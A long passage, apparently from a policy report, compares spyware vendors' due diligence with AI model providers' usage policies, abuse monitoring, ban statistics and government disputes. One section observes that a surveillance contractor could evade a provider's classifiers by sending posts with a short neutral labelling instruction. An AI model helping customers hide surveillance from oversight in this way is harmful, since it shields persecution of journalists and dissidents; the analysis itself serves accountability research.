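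WhatsApp sued NSO in 2019 over the use of WhatsApp's servers to attack about 1,400 of its users. A federal judge in California, Phyllis Hamilton, found NSO liable in December 2024, and a jury awarded $167 million in punitive damages the following May. In October 2025 Hamilton ruled the award excessive and cut it to about $4 million, but barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp's users again (Kovacs, 2025, *NSO Ordered to Stop Hacking WhatsApp, but Damages Cut to $4 Million*). NSO appealed.

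The injunction was hard to enforce. In June 2026 WhatsApp asked Hamilton to hold NSO in contempt after an investigator at Meta, WhatsApp's parent company, found 23 new accounts that resembled earlier NSO test accounts. WhatsApp would not explain in detail how he found them, because spyware companies could use that information to hide better. Hamilton ruled in October that the evidence was therefore insufficient (Smalley, 2026, *Judge denies WhatsApp's bid to hold spyware maker in contempt*). Apple had dropped its case against NSO in 2024 over similar concerns about disclosure.

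WhatsApp's case was also about access to its own systems, and a company with less money could hardly have pursued it for seven years. People whose phones or computers were infected have found it harder to get to court. Two Bahraini dissidents allege that Bahrain infected their computers with FinFisher, German-made spyware, while they were living in London in 2011. The UK Supreme Court ruled only in July 2026 that Bahrain could not claim immunity from their lawsuit, according to Computer Weekly's *Bahrain cannot claim sovereign immunity for spyware attack against UK dissidents* (2026).

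In October 2025 NSO confirmed that American investors, led by the film producer Robert Simonds, had bought control of the company. Its first transparency report under the new owners, published in January 2026, left out the numbers of customers refused, investigated and cut off. NSO was trying to enter the American market at the time and announced "a new phase of accountability". It had published the earlier figures voluntarily and was free to stop.

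### What a leak revealed about Hacking Team

Outsiders can read the internal discussions of Hacking Team, a spyware vendor from Milan, whereas with NSO they mostly see the infected phones and have to guess what the company discussed beforehand. In its customer policy, Hacking Team promised to review buyers for credible human rights concerns and to refuse countries blacklisted by the United Nations or the European Union. It also said that an outside panel of technical and legal experts reviewed proposed sales.

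In July 2015 a hacker published about 400 gigabytes of Hacking Team's emails, contracts and invoices. The company's outside review appears to have consisted largely of advice from a commercial law firm. Its customers included security agencies in Ethiopia, Bahrain, Saudi Arabia and Sudan. Sudan's intelligence service had agreed in 2012 to pay €960,000. When UN investigators asked about Sudan, Hacking Team eventually replied that it had no current business there. This was true only because it had suspended the account about two months before replying, after the investigators first contacted it.

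The emails about Ethiopia give even less reason to expect a vendor to act once it knows of an abuse. In February 2014 Citizen Lab reported that someone had used Hacking Team's software against journalists at an Ethiopian broadcaster based abroad. The company did not suspend the customer's account until around the time of a second report, in March 2015, and its managers were soon discussing a new contract. One argued for it partly because of the money. Under the OECD's reasoning about companies that learn of a harm and carry on, Hacking Team had very probably moved from being linked to the abuse to contributing to it.

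Italy withdrew Hacking Team's broad export authorisation at the end of March 2016, almost nine months after the leak. The company then needed a separate licence for each country outside the EU.

Without the leak, Hacking Team's policy would probably still look like a serious attempt at due diligence. NSO's procedure is more detailed and NSO has given up more revenue, so the two companies may well have behaved differently, but a published policy is not enough to show whether they did.

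### Selling only to democracies

Paragon, an Israeli company founded in 2019, tried to avoid the problem by limiting who it sold to. It presented itself as a responsible alternative to NSO that sold its spyware, Graphite, only to democratic governments. That rule is much easier to apply than a score built from nine indices.

In January 2025 WhatsApp warned some 90 users that they had been targeted with Graphite, Paragon's spyware. Those in Italy included Francesco Cancellato, the editor of the news site Fanpage, and founders of a group that rescues migrants at sea. Paragon ended its Italian contracts soon afterwards. It later said that the authorities had declined its offer to help establish whether anyone had used Graphite against Cancellato. The Italian government disputed Paragon's account of how the contracts ended.

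The Italian parliament's intelligence committee concluded in June 2025 that the intelligence services had used Graphite against the rescuers, with legal authorisation, but found no evidence that they had targeted Cancellato. That month, Citizen Lab reported traces of Graphite on the phones of two more journalists, one of them Cancellato's colleague at Fanpage. Paragon had acted quickly and given up a customer in a G7 country, which is more than Hacking Team did. But it acted only after WhatsApp's warning, and closing the account did not reveal who had spied on the journalists.

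A democracy's laws may also permit the surveillance that a vendor promised to prevent. Paragon signed a $2 million contract with ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, in September 2024. The Biden administration paused the contract to check that it complied with an executive order on commercial spyware, and the Trump administration lifted the pause in August 2025. A vendor that checks only whether a customer's country is a democracy cannot use that check to decide whether to help such an agency find migrants.

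Intellexa, a group of companies behind the spyware Predator, made no promises comparable to NSO's or Paragon's. In 2022 a scandal broke in Greece over the use of Predator against journalists and politicians. The United States put Intellexa on the Entity List in 2023 and in March 2024 imposed financial sanctions on its founder, Tal Dilian, and several connected companies. Researchers were still finding Predator in use in 2025. That December, the US Treasury lifted the sanctions on three people it had linked to the group. In February 2026 an Athens court convicted four people from the businesses involved. The four could still appeal, and no government official was on trial with them.

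A leaked training video, which Amnesty analysed in December 2025, indicated that Intellexa's staff could connect remotely to at least some customers' Predator systems and see information about the people those customers targeted. Intellexa therefore seems to have been able to know what these customers were doing, although vendors commonly say they cannot. There is no sign that the company used its access to protect anyone.

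### Two companies that withdrew

Some vendors have changed their decisions after outsiders presented evidence. Cellebrite, an Israeli company, sells police forces equipment that unlocks phones and copies their contents. Police must physically have the phone, so the equipment's use is more limited than that of spyware, but the contents are just as private. In December 2024 Amnesty reported that Serbian authorities had used Cellebrite's equipment to unlock the phones of a journalist and activists, and had then installed spyware on some of the phones. Cellebrite investigated and announced in February 2025 that it had stopped the relevant Serbian customers from using its products.

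Cellebrite took about ten weeks to act. The evidence was unusually good because Amnesty had examined the phones and could show that someone had unlocked them while the police held them. Acting also carried little commercial risk, since Serbia was presumably a small part of Cellebrite's business.

Sandvine, a company with Canadian origins that makes equipment for managing internet traffic, took longer. In 2018 Citizen Lab linked its devices to the delivery of spyware in Turkey. In September 2023 Citizen Lab reported that someone had used Sandvine equipment to redirect an Egyptian opposition politician's phone towards Predator. The US government put the company on the Entity List in February 2024. By that September, Sandvine had announced that it was leaving 56 countries it considered undemocratic, including Egypt, and in October the government took it off the list.

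The order of events suggests that the listing, more than the research, changed Sandvine's behaviour. Sandvine's equipment also has ordinary uses, such as keeping video calls from freezing, so the company could leave the worst markets and stay in business. NSO sells almost nothing that a telephone company would want, so a similar retreat would cost it much more.

### The Pall Mall Process

Governments have meanwhile tried to agree on common rules. Britain and France launched the Pall Mall Process in London in February 2024 to deal with "commercial cyber intrusion capabilities", which include spyware. In April 2025 it produced a code of practice for states, and 27 countries have signed it.

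The Pall Mall Process code is voluntary, and its strongest commitments apply to governments as export licensors and buyers. Governments should consider the risk of internal repression when they license exports, and assess vendors against the UN Guiding Principles when they buy. The commitments most relevant to vendors' own checks are weaker. States undertake only to explore opportunities to encourage vendors to carry out human rights due diligence, and to explore know-your-customer requirements and ways of excluding irresponsible vendors from government contracts, so they could comply by discussing these measures without adopting any.

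Guidelines for the industry followed on 11 November 2026. Under these, companies that develop, sell or finance hacking tools should vet customers, build in safeguards against misuse and monitor for abuse. They should also stop sales and support when serious misuse is a credible risk, but need only "consider" remedies for victims (Martin, 2026, *Britain, France set out first guidelines for commercial hacking firms*). Fourteen of the 43 countries represented at the conference endorsed the guidelines, including the United States, Germany and Japan. The guidelines carry no penalties, so any pressure to comply has to come from the governments that buy the tools or license their export.

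Civil society groups had asked for measures including compulsory kill switches and stronger due diligence, but did not get them. Gayatri Khandhadai of the Business and Human Rights Centre said there was little evidence that spyware companies met even their minimum responsibilities. Allison Pytlak of the Stimson Center, an American think tank, thought the final text balanced security and human rights better than earlier drafts. But she pointed out that states have no common way to report what they do under either document (Starks, 2026, *Industry guidelines for offensive cyber tools unveiled through international Pall Mall Process*).

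The process may still help if large buyers use it. A vendor that wants US or German government contracts would have a reason to turn down a secret police force elsewhere. But other vendors could specialise in the customers it turns down, and Recorded Future, in *From Pegasus to Pall Mall*, expects the market to divide roughly this way. A vendor can also use the process to improve its reputation, as NSO did when its January 2026 report presented it as a practical contributor to the talks.

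### How far the comparison goes

The UN Guiding Principles assume that a company can investigate its own customers honestly. This is hard for spyware vendors because the police forces, intelligence agencies and armies they most need to check provide nearly all their income. Losing one of these customers can cost a vendor millions.

Most customers of model providers are businesses with no interest in repression, and few account for much of a provider's revenue. If the market research firm from the earlier example started working for a ministry, its provider could close the account and lose little revenue. A provider should therefore find it easier than NSO to be strict. This advantage disappears with its largest customers, such as a defence ministry or a company that builds its whole product range on the model, which are often the ones that can do the most harm.

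NSO could pay for investigators and site visits because a single contract was worth millions. No foundation model provider can spend that much on an account that brings in fifty dollars a month, even though a customer can do severe harm with one. Checks before the sale will therefore usually be much less thorough than NSO's, which failed with roughly one customer in ten.

After a sale, model providers can check how a customer uses their product more easily than NSO can. NSO needs its customer's permission to open the log. A provider that stores requests for 30 days can run a classifier over them or, where its terms allow, read those that look suspicious, so it doesn't have to rely on the customer's account. With zero data retention, the provider gives up much of this advantage and will be as poorly informed as NSO when an allegation arrives. It has a better reason than NSO for limiting its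 own access, since hospitals and law firms also want their data kept private. But a provider that offers zero retention to a police contractor cannot later use its lack of logs as an excuse.

Model providers compare least favourably with spyware vendors on outside scrutiny. Apart from the leaks, almost everything known about abuse by spyware customers comes from traces on victims' phones or from companies such as WhatsApp that noticed an attack on their own systems. If a police force uses a model to match a dissident's anonymous posts to her name, it leaves no trace on her phone for Citizen Lab to examine and no attack for WhatsApp to detect.

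Outsiders would have to rely on leaks, procurement records and a customer's own advertising, which are much less likely to reveal a particular victim. Hacking Team kept Ethiopia as a customer after a public report gave technical evidence of abuse. A model provider may never face such a report, so it has a greater need to do its own checks for abuse.

Spyware vendors have shown that a company can cut off even a government customer. NSO's lawyers told reporters that the company had shut down customers' systems several times, according to OCCRP's *NSO Group Responds*, and Cellebrite did much the same in Serbia. A model provider can cut off a customer at least as easily, but the effect may be smaller because the customer can often switch to a rival, whereas few companies can break into a current iPhone.

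The biggest difference between spyware vendors and model developers is their product. Spyware always intrudes on somebody, and at best the target is a criminal and a judge has approved. A vendor can therefore reasonably refuse a secret police force outright. A government clinic in the same country may use a model to translate vaccination leaflets, and NSO's rule of refusing every country that scores below 25 would cut off the clinic along with the police. Developers can avoid this by judging each agency separately, as the European arms-export criterion allows, but the police may then try to get access through a customer that looks like the clinic.

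## What do providers' usage policies forbid, and how well are they enforced?

A model provider's usage policy lists what customers may not do with a model, much as NSO's contracts limited what a government could do with Pegasus. Developers make these policies binding by including them in their terms of service or in a model's licence, according to Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024). A customer who breaks the policy therefore breaks a contract, and the provider can close the account without going to court. The people the customer harms are not parties to that contract.

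### Six policies on five subjects

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* took its current form on 12 November 2026, and OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) did so on 20 November. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) is much shorter. Microsoft's code of conduct for businesses that use its AI services, including OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud, reached version 2.0 in April 2025. The other two policies are the *Usage Policy* (2025) of Mistral AI, a French developer, and the August 2026 policy of SpaceXSI (2026), formerly xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok.

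| Provider | Surveillance and tracking | Biometric identification | Suppression of speech | Weapons | Decisions about people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No tracking "without that person's consent" | No facial recognition for tracking | No finding content "to censor on behalf of a government organization" | No weapons development or targeting | None in policing or criminal justice; human review and disclosure in other high-risk areas |
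| OpenAI | No monitoring or profiling "without their authorization" | No "real-time remote biometric identification in public spaces" | No interference with people's "exercise of human rights" | No "weapons development, procurement, or use" | No high-stakes automation "without human review" |
| Google | No tracking or monitoring "without their consent" | No use of biometrics "without legally-required consent" | Not named | Not named | No harmful automated decisions "without human supervision" |
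| Microsoft | No "ongoing surveillance" without valid consent | Only for approved customers, with extra limits on police | Not named | Not named | None "without appropriate human oversight" |
| Mistral | Not named, but no violation of privacy | Not named | Not named | No content related to "weapons development, military and warfare" | Not named |
| SpaceXSI | No "stalking, doxing" or espionage | Not named | Not named | No "weapons of mass destruction" | No "high-stakes automated decisions" |

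A broader clause may still forbid a use that a policy does not name, since all six policies require customers to obey the law and most prohibit harassment. But a government that persecutes its critics often does so under its own laws. Google's biometrics clause requires consent only where the law does, and one of Microsoft's clauses covers only "unlawful" tracking, although the next forbids ongoing surveillance without consent. Anthropic's clause on tracking does not depend on local law, so it is closer to the UN Guiding Principles, which also go beyond national law.

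Anthropic's ban also covers data already collected. It forbids customers to build or improve surveillance tools, or to unmask people behind anonymous accounts to harass or surveil them. Those clauses clearly cover the monitoring company from the earlier example, which wanted to match names across accounts for the police. Under OpenAI's policy, the monitoring company would need approval because its product serves law enforcement. Mistral would have to rely on its general privacy clause. SpaceXSI would have to rely on its ban on stalking and doxing, and the monitoring company could argue that police work doesn't count as either.

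Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* applies the company's surveillance ban to agents, systems in which a model carries out a task over many steps. An agent could follow a critic's posts for weeks with hardly any human effort.

Anthropic is the only one of the six to name government censorship. OpenAI's clause on human rights is broader and could cover forms of repression that nobody anticipated. But it gives customers little idea of what it forbids, and an outsider would struggle to show that OpenAI had failed to apply it.

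OpenAI's ban on biometric identification in public spaces covers only real-time use. A police force that compares yesterday's protest footage with passport photos would not break that clause, though it might break OpenAI's rules on profiling or on facial recognition databases. Microsoft forbids facial recognition by or for state and local police in the United States. Its only worldwide ban on police facial recognition covers real-time use on mobile cameras, such as body cameras worn on patrol.

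The weapons clauses differ most. Anthropic forbids customers to develop software for "targeting, fire control, or engagement", whereas SpaceXSI names only biological, chemical and other weapons of mass destruction. Mistral's clause is less strict than it looks, because it appears in a list of illegal activities and the policy does not apply to products that run on a customer's or partner's own computers. AFP's *Mistral says would not interfere if its AI is used* (2026) reports that defence brings in 10 to 15 percent of Mistral's revenue and that the company has contracts with the French, Singaporean and Luxembourg armed forces. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, told the agency that "choices about deployment and usage are not our business", though he accepted that Mistral is responsible for choosing its customers.

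For consequential decisions, most of the policies rely on a human reviewer. Under Anthropic's rules, a model may recommend whether someone should receive welfare or asylum, but a qualified person must review the recommendation and be able to change it, and the applicant must be told that AI was involved. These requirements do not apply to internal summaries and analysis. An asylum officer could therefore have a model summarise a file, miss an error in the summary and reject the application without mentioning AI. OpenAI also requires human review in migration cases, but its policy does not require that the applicant be told about the use of AI.

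### Exceptions and changes of mind

Anthropic may agree to different restrictions with "certain governmental customers" if it considers the remaining safeguards adequate. Because its standard policy forbids targeting and battlefield management, an army that wants Claude for either purpose needs such an agreement. OpenAI requires prior approval for any national security, intelligence or police use, and may grant individual partners exceptions to other rules. It reviews the partner, the proposed use and the safeguards. Even approved customers may not use its tools for "mass domestic surveillance", a phrase that does not obviously cover surveillance of people in other countries.

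Microsoft's code makes an exception for government officials, who may lawfully use its services to infer sensitive facts about people, but only under judicial oversight in a jurisdiction with "a fair and independent judiciary". This test is sensible, but the code doesn't list the jurisdictions that meet it. Google can make an exception whenever "substantial benefits to the public" outweigh the harm, and almost any interior ministry would claim such benefits.

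Usage policies mostly cover how a model is used, while human rights due diligence starts with who the customer is. Anthropic says its policy does not categorically exclude any industry. A spyware vendor could apparently use Claude for its accounting, as long as it did not use the model for its spyware. An arms-export official would review the vendor's past conduct before approving an export, but a provider that applied only its usage policy would have no reason to.

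Providers can also rewrite these rules at any time. Google's AI Principles once included a pledge not to pursue weapons, or surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. In 2024, Google's *Explore our Privacy Policy, Terms of Service and AI Principles* still referred to "specific application areas we will not pursue", but Google removed the pledge in February 2025. This took away a public reason for Google to refuse a military or intelligence contract, but it gave customers no new permissions because the pledge had restricted Google itself.

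Other changes have been smaller. In 2025 Anthropic prohibited "voter and campaign targeting", but its November 2026 policy no longer contains a blanket ban on personalised vote targeting, according to *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026). Mistral used to promise to investigate reports of abuse promptly. Since June 2026 it has promised only to take "the necessary measures as soon as possible", according to the *Change record* (2026) from ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms.

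None of the six policies cites the UN Guiding Principles. Microsoft and Google cite them in separate human rights statements, but their usage policies are no stricter than Anthropic's on surveillance or censorship. Such a statement is more useful if the company also examines its own sales. For example, an assessment of Microsoft's business with governments and law enforcement analyzes causation for New York's Domain Awareness System, a police surveillance network.

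### From accepting the terms to losing the account

When a customer accepts the terms, the provider knows only what the customer has told it. OpenAI used to do more at this stage. Until October 2022, according to its policy's changelog, developers had to wait for OpenAI to approve their applications, and until that November they had to register them. OpenAI then switched to automated and manual monitoring. Its approval requirement for police and national security uses restores part of the old system for the customers most likely to need review, but a contractor could avoid that review by describing its product as market research.

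Classifiers score the text of requests and answers, and some can block an answer immediately. They check every request that passes through them, which no human team could do. Anthropic describes its real-time safeguards as covering "select domains", and the two access programmes it names are for cybersecurity and the life sciences. A request to summarise 200 political posts does not look dangerous on its own, as a request for a nerve agent recipe would. Anthropic could train a classifier to recognise profiling, but it would probably also flag campaign researchers and journalists. Anthropic warns that a block does not show that the user broke a rule.

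Human reviewers can consider context that a classifier may miss. If the provider has stored the text, reviewers can compare requests from different days, read the customer's instructions to the model and check them against the stated purpose. Google says it combines automated systems with human review to find misuse. But reviewers are unlikely to look at an account that nothing has flagged, so they may never see a case that the classifier misses.

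Outside reports of abuse could make up for some of this. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes automated detection and user reports for the services the Act covers. But a persecuted journalist is usually not a user of the persecutor's product. Microsoft asks anyone reporting abuse to include, if possible, the service information returned with an API call, which the customer would have in its records but the journalist would never have seen.

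If the provider finds a likely violation, it can warn the customer, slow or limit access, or suspend or close the account. Anthropic added warnings to its list of measures in November 2026, according to ConductAtlas. A warning is fairer than immediate closure to a customer who has misunderstood the rules, but it also gives a secret police contractor a chance to copy its files and move to another account.

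Anthropic can cut off a customer it suspects of a violation without proving that anyone was harmed. This low threshold makes mistakes more likely, but the customer can appeal, and a reviewer can then reconsider the evidence and hear the customer's explanation. The person whom the customer targeted has no equivalent procedure if the provider leaves the account open.

The last step in enforcement is a public report, in which providers give the number of accounts they banned and describe cases they chose themselves. Readers can learn from these reports how some abusers work, but they cannot check the cases that the provider left out.

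### What zero data retention removes

Under zero data retention, a provider can still check each request as it arrives and refuse to answer, but it cannot review the text later. This matters most when the first warning comes from outside the provider. If a human rights organisation reports that the translation company is compiling files on exiled journalists, the provider cannot search last month's requests for the journalists' names.

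Zero retention can also make it harder for a wrongly accused customer to appeal. If a classifier has misread a lawyer's account of torture, the provider may have the high score but not the document it needs to correct the mistake. The lawyer can supply the document for the appeal, but only by giving up the confidentiality that zero retention was meant to protect.

The provider could keep less revealing information, such as a running count of a customer's requests by subject. For the market research firm, this count would show a shift from product reviews to politics without recording what anyone had written. OpenAI's pattern alerts work on a similar principle. The count could justify asking the firm what has changed, but it could not show whether the firm is now measuring public opinion or listing people for arrest.

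### How many accounts lose access

The most detailed figures come from Anthropic's transparency reports of February 2025, August 2025 and January 2026, and from its latest published counts. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
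| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

Anthropic banned nearly eight times as many accounts in the first half of 2026 as in the six months before. This shows that it can enforce rules on a very large scale, but the totals are almost useless for measuring repression. They include bans for terms of service violations and for signing up from an unsupported location, and do not separate these from bans for abuses such as stalking. They also do not separate API customers from users of Claude's own apps, and one person may have opened hundreds of the banned accounts.

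The share of appeals that succeeded more than tripled in 2026, perhaps because Anthropic made more mistakes as it banned more accounts, or because it became more willing to correct them. Only about 3.5% of banned accounts led to an appeal, so the number of mistakes could be much higher than 42,000. It could also be close to 42,000 if most of the users who didn't appeal knew why they had lost access.

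Enforcing the rules can also reduce a provider's revenue. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026), Anthropic estimated in its filing before going public that customers whose use violated its rules provided 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. It also warned that tighter restrictions could slow its growth. Repression presumably accounts for a small part of that revenue, but a provider that can easily afford to lose one small customer may find it expensive to enforce all of its rules against every customer who breaks them.

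### Repression in the threat reports

The threat reports contain better evidence about repression than the totals do. In February 2025 OpenAI described accounts, probably from China, whose users were working on a tool to monitor social media for calls to protest over human rights in China. OpenAI found the accounts because the users had asked ChatGPT to help debug the tool's code. ChatGPT also helped write descriptions of the tool for prospective buyers. OpenAI banned the accounts, but this did not stop the tool from working, because it apparently ran on a version of Llama, Meta's open-weight model.

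In its October 2025 report, OpenAI described a user who wanted help with a proposal for a system that would compare the travel of Uyghurs and other people considered "high-risk" with police records. Another asked for promotional material for a tool that would scan social media for political, ethnic and religious content. OpenAI banned both users. It is unclear whether anyone built or used either system. The model helped with documents about surveillance systems, but OpenAI did not report that the model itself had tracked anyone.

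Similarly, the user with ties to Chinese law enforcement was discovered because they asked for help with reports. ChatGPT refused to plan one campaign, but the refusal may have had little effect, since OpenAI found signs of similar activity online.

In all these cases, the users described what they were doing in ordinary language. An API customer has much less reason to do so, because its software can send each post with the same short instruction, such as "label this A, B or C", and keep the names and the purpose in its own database. OpenAI may well have missed users who were more careful than these.

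Anthropic's September 2026 threat report is mainly about hacking and covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, all involving the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious activity on its stronger Fable and Mythos models and pointed to their additional safeguards against hacking. Those safeguards might not stop someone from compiling files on dissidents, so this finding is only weak evidence about repression.

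No provider can count the abuse it has missed. An outside researcher could estimate part of it by opening test accounts, sending requests that imitate a surveillance contractor's, and recording how long each account stays open. The researcher would need the provider's permission, because OpenAI forbids "unsolicited safety testing" and Anthropic forbids users from bypassing its safeguards without authorization. If a provider ran such tests and published the results, outsiders could judge its enforcement better than they can from the number of accounts it has banned.

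The reports also rarely cover what customers do after a ban. Anthropic forbids banned users from returning through another account, but it cannot stop them from going to a competitor. If ten providers each ban the same contractor, their statistics will show ten successes, even if the contractor never stopped working. Sharing information would help, and Anthropic says it passed intelligence to authorities and industry partners "where appropriate".

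That statement does not mention the people its customers targeted. WhatsApp could warn around 90 people about Paragon's spyware because they were its own users. A model provider may have only a name from a prompt and no safe way to contact that person. A warning could also reveal a customer's confidential data or reach the wrong person. But if the police are about to trace a journalist through her anonymous account, a warning might help her more than closing the customer's account. A provider could pass the warning on through an organisation that already works with people at risk.

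### Is monitoring customers a form of surveillance?

A provider that searches its customers' texts for signs of surveillance is itself monitoring people, most of whom have done nothing wrong. The texts may include medical notes, legal advice or a dissident's letters. A government can also demand what the provider has stored. Under American law, an agency can ask a company to preserve data for 90 days while the agency seeks an order to obtain it. For 2024, Anthropic reported between 0 and 99 national security letters, orders and directives, affecting between 0 and 99 accounts. Those numbers are small, but a single request could expose a journalist's sources.

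A provider can look for abuse without having its staff read everything. Anthropic's Clio system, which the company described in December 2024, uses a model to summarise conversations, leave out private details and group similar conversations together. Analysts see a description of each group that meets a minimum size. They can use these descriptions to spot many accounts sending nearly identical requests, which might point to a coordinated operation.

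The minimum size that protects an innocent user's privacy can also hide a small customer with twelve journalists on its list. To find that customer, the provider has to look at individual accounts, which weakens the privacy protection. A machine also processes every text, even if no employee reads it.

The objection is therefore a good reason to limit monitoring but a weak reason to abandon it. The provider's computers have to process a customer's text to answer it, so a brief automated check adds little intrusion. Keeping the text for months and letting employees search it adds a lot. A provider can limit longer storage and employee searches to accounts it has a specific reason to suspect, record who looks at the text, and delete it when the inquiry ends. It should also tell customers in advance when this can happen, so that a lawyer with a client in danger can decide whether to use the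 model.

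## What happens when the customer is a government?

A government can do more harm with a model than any private customer, because it can imprison or kill the people it identifies. It can also classify its use of the model and punish a supplier that objects. Secrecy was the main problem in Microsoft's dealings with the Israeli military. Anthropic faced both secrecy and punishment in its dispute with the US Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense.

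### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Unit 8200 collects signals intelligence for the Israeli military, as the National Security Agency does for the United States. On 6 August 2025, the Guardian, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew news site Local Call reported that the unit had been storing Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, since 2022. According to their sources, the system took in millions of calls a day from Gaza and the West Bank and usually kept them for about a month, so an officer who became interested in someone could listen to that person's earlier calls. The sources said the military had used the recordings to help prepare air strikes in Gaza and to find grounds for arresting people in the West Bank.

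Leaked documents showed that Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held about 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equivalent to roughly 200 million hours of audio. It is unclear how much of this was phone calls. One person would need more than 22,000 years to listen to that much audio, so an archive this large is useful only with software that can search it. The dispute was mainly about storage, but it also matters for model providers because models can transcribe, translate and summarise recordings that people would not have time to listen to.

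The arrangement went back to a meeting in late 2021 between Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Yossi Sariel, who then commanded Unit 8200. They discussed moving intelligence material into a separate area of Azure. Microsoft said Nadella did not know what data the unit planned to store, though he could have asked at the meeting.

Microsoft had already reviewed its work for Israel's defence ministry after earlier press reports and employee protests. In May 2025 it announced that its staff and an outside firm had found no evidence so far that the military had used Azure or Microsoft's AI to target or harm people in Gaza. It acknowledged that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did on other companies' clouds. After the August report, Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to lead a second review.

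In the second review, the reviewers did not open the ministry's files, because Microsoft had promised its customers privacy. They relied on Microsoft's financial records, emails and internal documents, which supported parts of the press reports, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. On 25 September 2025, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had disabled some cloud storage and AI services used by a unit of the ministry. He said Microsoft does not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians in any country.

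Many of those business records must have existed during the first review. The Guardian had also reported that Microsoft executives worried whether some employees in Israel had told the first reviewers everything they knew. So the first review may have failed more because of whom Microsoft asked, and what it asked them, than because it could not read the files. A cloud company will rarely have the evidence about particular strikes that it needs to find out whether its service helped to harm someone in Gaza, but it can start with an invoice when it wants to find out why an intelligence agency needs so much storage.

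Microsoft's decision to end its part in the surveillance came seven weeks after the August article and probably had a limited effect. According to the Guardian, Unit 8200 moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the article, and sources said it planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. There is no sign that the surveillance stopped. Microsoft continued to provide services to the rest of the ministry, including cybersecurity.

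In June 2026 Microsoft announced stricter human rights checks on security customers worldwide and new channels for employees to report concerns, according to Ynet's *After the storm over the IDF and 8200* (2026, in Hebrew). The reporting channels could be especially useful because engineers who help a military customer set up its system may learn its purpose long before a compliance officer does. The dispute has also spread to other Israeli customers. i24NEWS's *Microsoft faces Dutch privacy complaint over alleged Israeli surveillance of Palestinians* (2026) reports that two advocacy groups have cited whistleblower evidence linking data at Microsoft's Dutch facility to an Israeli government app used by Palestinians.

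### The two uses Anthropic refused

From March 2025, before its dispute with Anthropic, the Department of War used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security customers, under looser rules than Anthropic's ordinary usage policy. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), these rules allowed the Department to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive hacking. They still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without a human decision. The Department did not treat these limits as a security risk at the time, and in July 2025 it gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

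That autumn, during talks about putting Claude on the Department's GenAI.mil platform, officials demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two.

Anthropic had different reasons for its positions on surveillance and weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI makes forms of surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address. For example, American agencies can buy people's location records and other personal data from brokers, and a model might combine them into a picture of everyone's life, which no team of analysts could do. He also argued that Claude was not reliable enough for use in weapons, given the consequences of a mistake. That argument would no longer apply if models became reliable enough, but the surveillance problem gets worse as models become more capable.

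On 9 January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" terms into every contract for AI services. On 24 February, he gave Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, until 5 pm on 27 February to agree. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage or subvert military systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without Anthropic's limits on its use. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

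Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Department and some other agencies six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred companies that work with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic, including activity unrelated to defence.

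More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns, and one partner switched to a rival's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic feared that the full measures would cut its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars, damage that a customer could not do just by ceasing to buy.

### Two rulings on the blacklisting

Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She set aside the designation made under a procurement law that defines a supply chain risk as the danger that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. She also found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism.

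Lin had good evidence for retaliation. In the memorandum behind the designation, Under Secretary Emil Michael complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". On 4 March, after Hegseth had signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Officials who seriously feared sabotage would hardly have kept negotiating.

On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. That designation rested on a 2018 law, which the majority read more broadly. *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a post on the AI disputes blog Bot Mutiny, explains that under this reading the risk can come from "any person" who manipulates a product in a way that prevents it from functioning, even with good intentions. The majority also found that the Department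 had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views.

Some evidence supports that explanation too. Anthropic had advocated AI safety for years without being punished, and the government acted only after contract talks deadlocked. But that explanation does not easily account for Hegseth's attempt to stop unrelated companies from doing business with Anthropic, which Lin also blocked.

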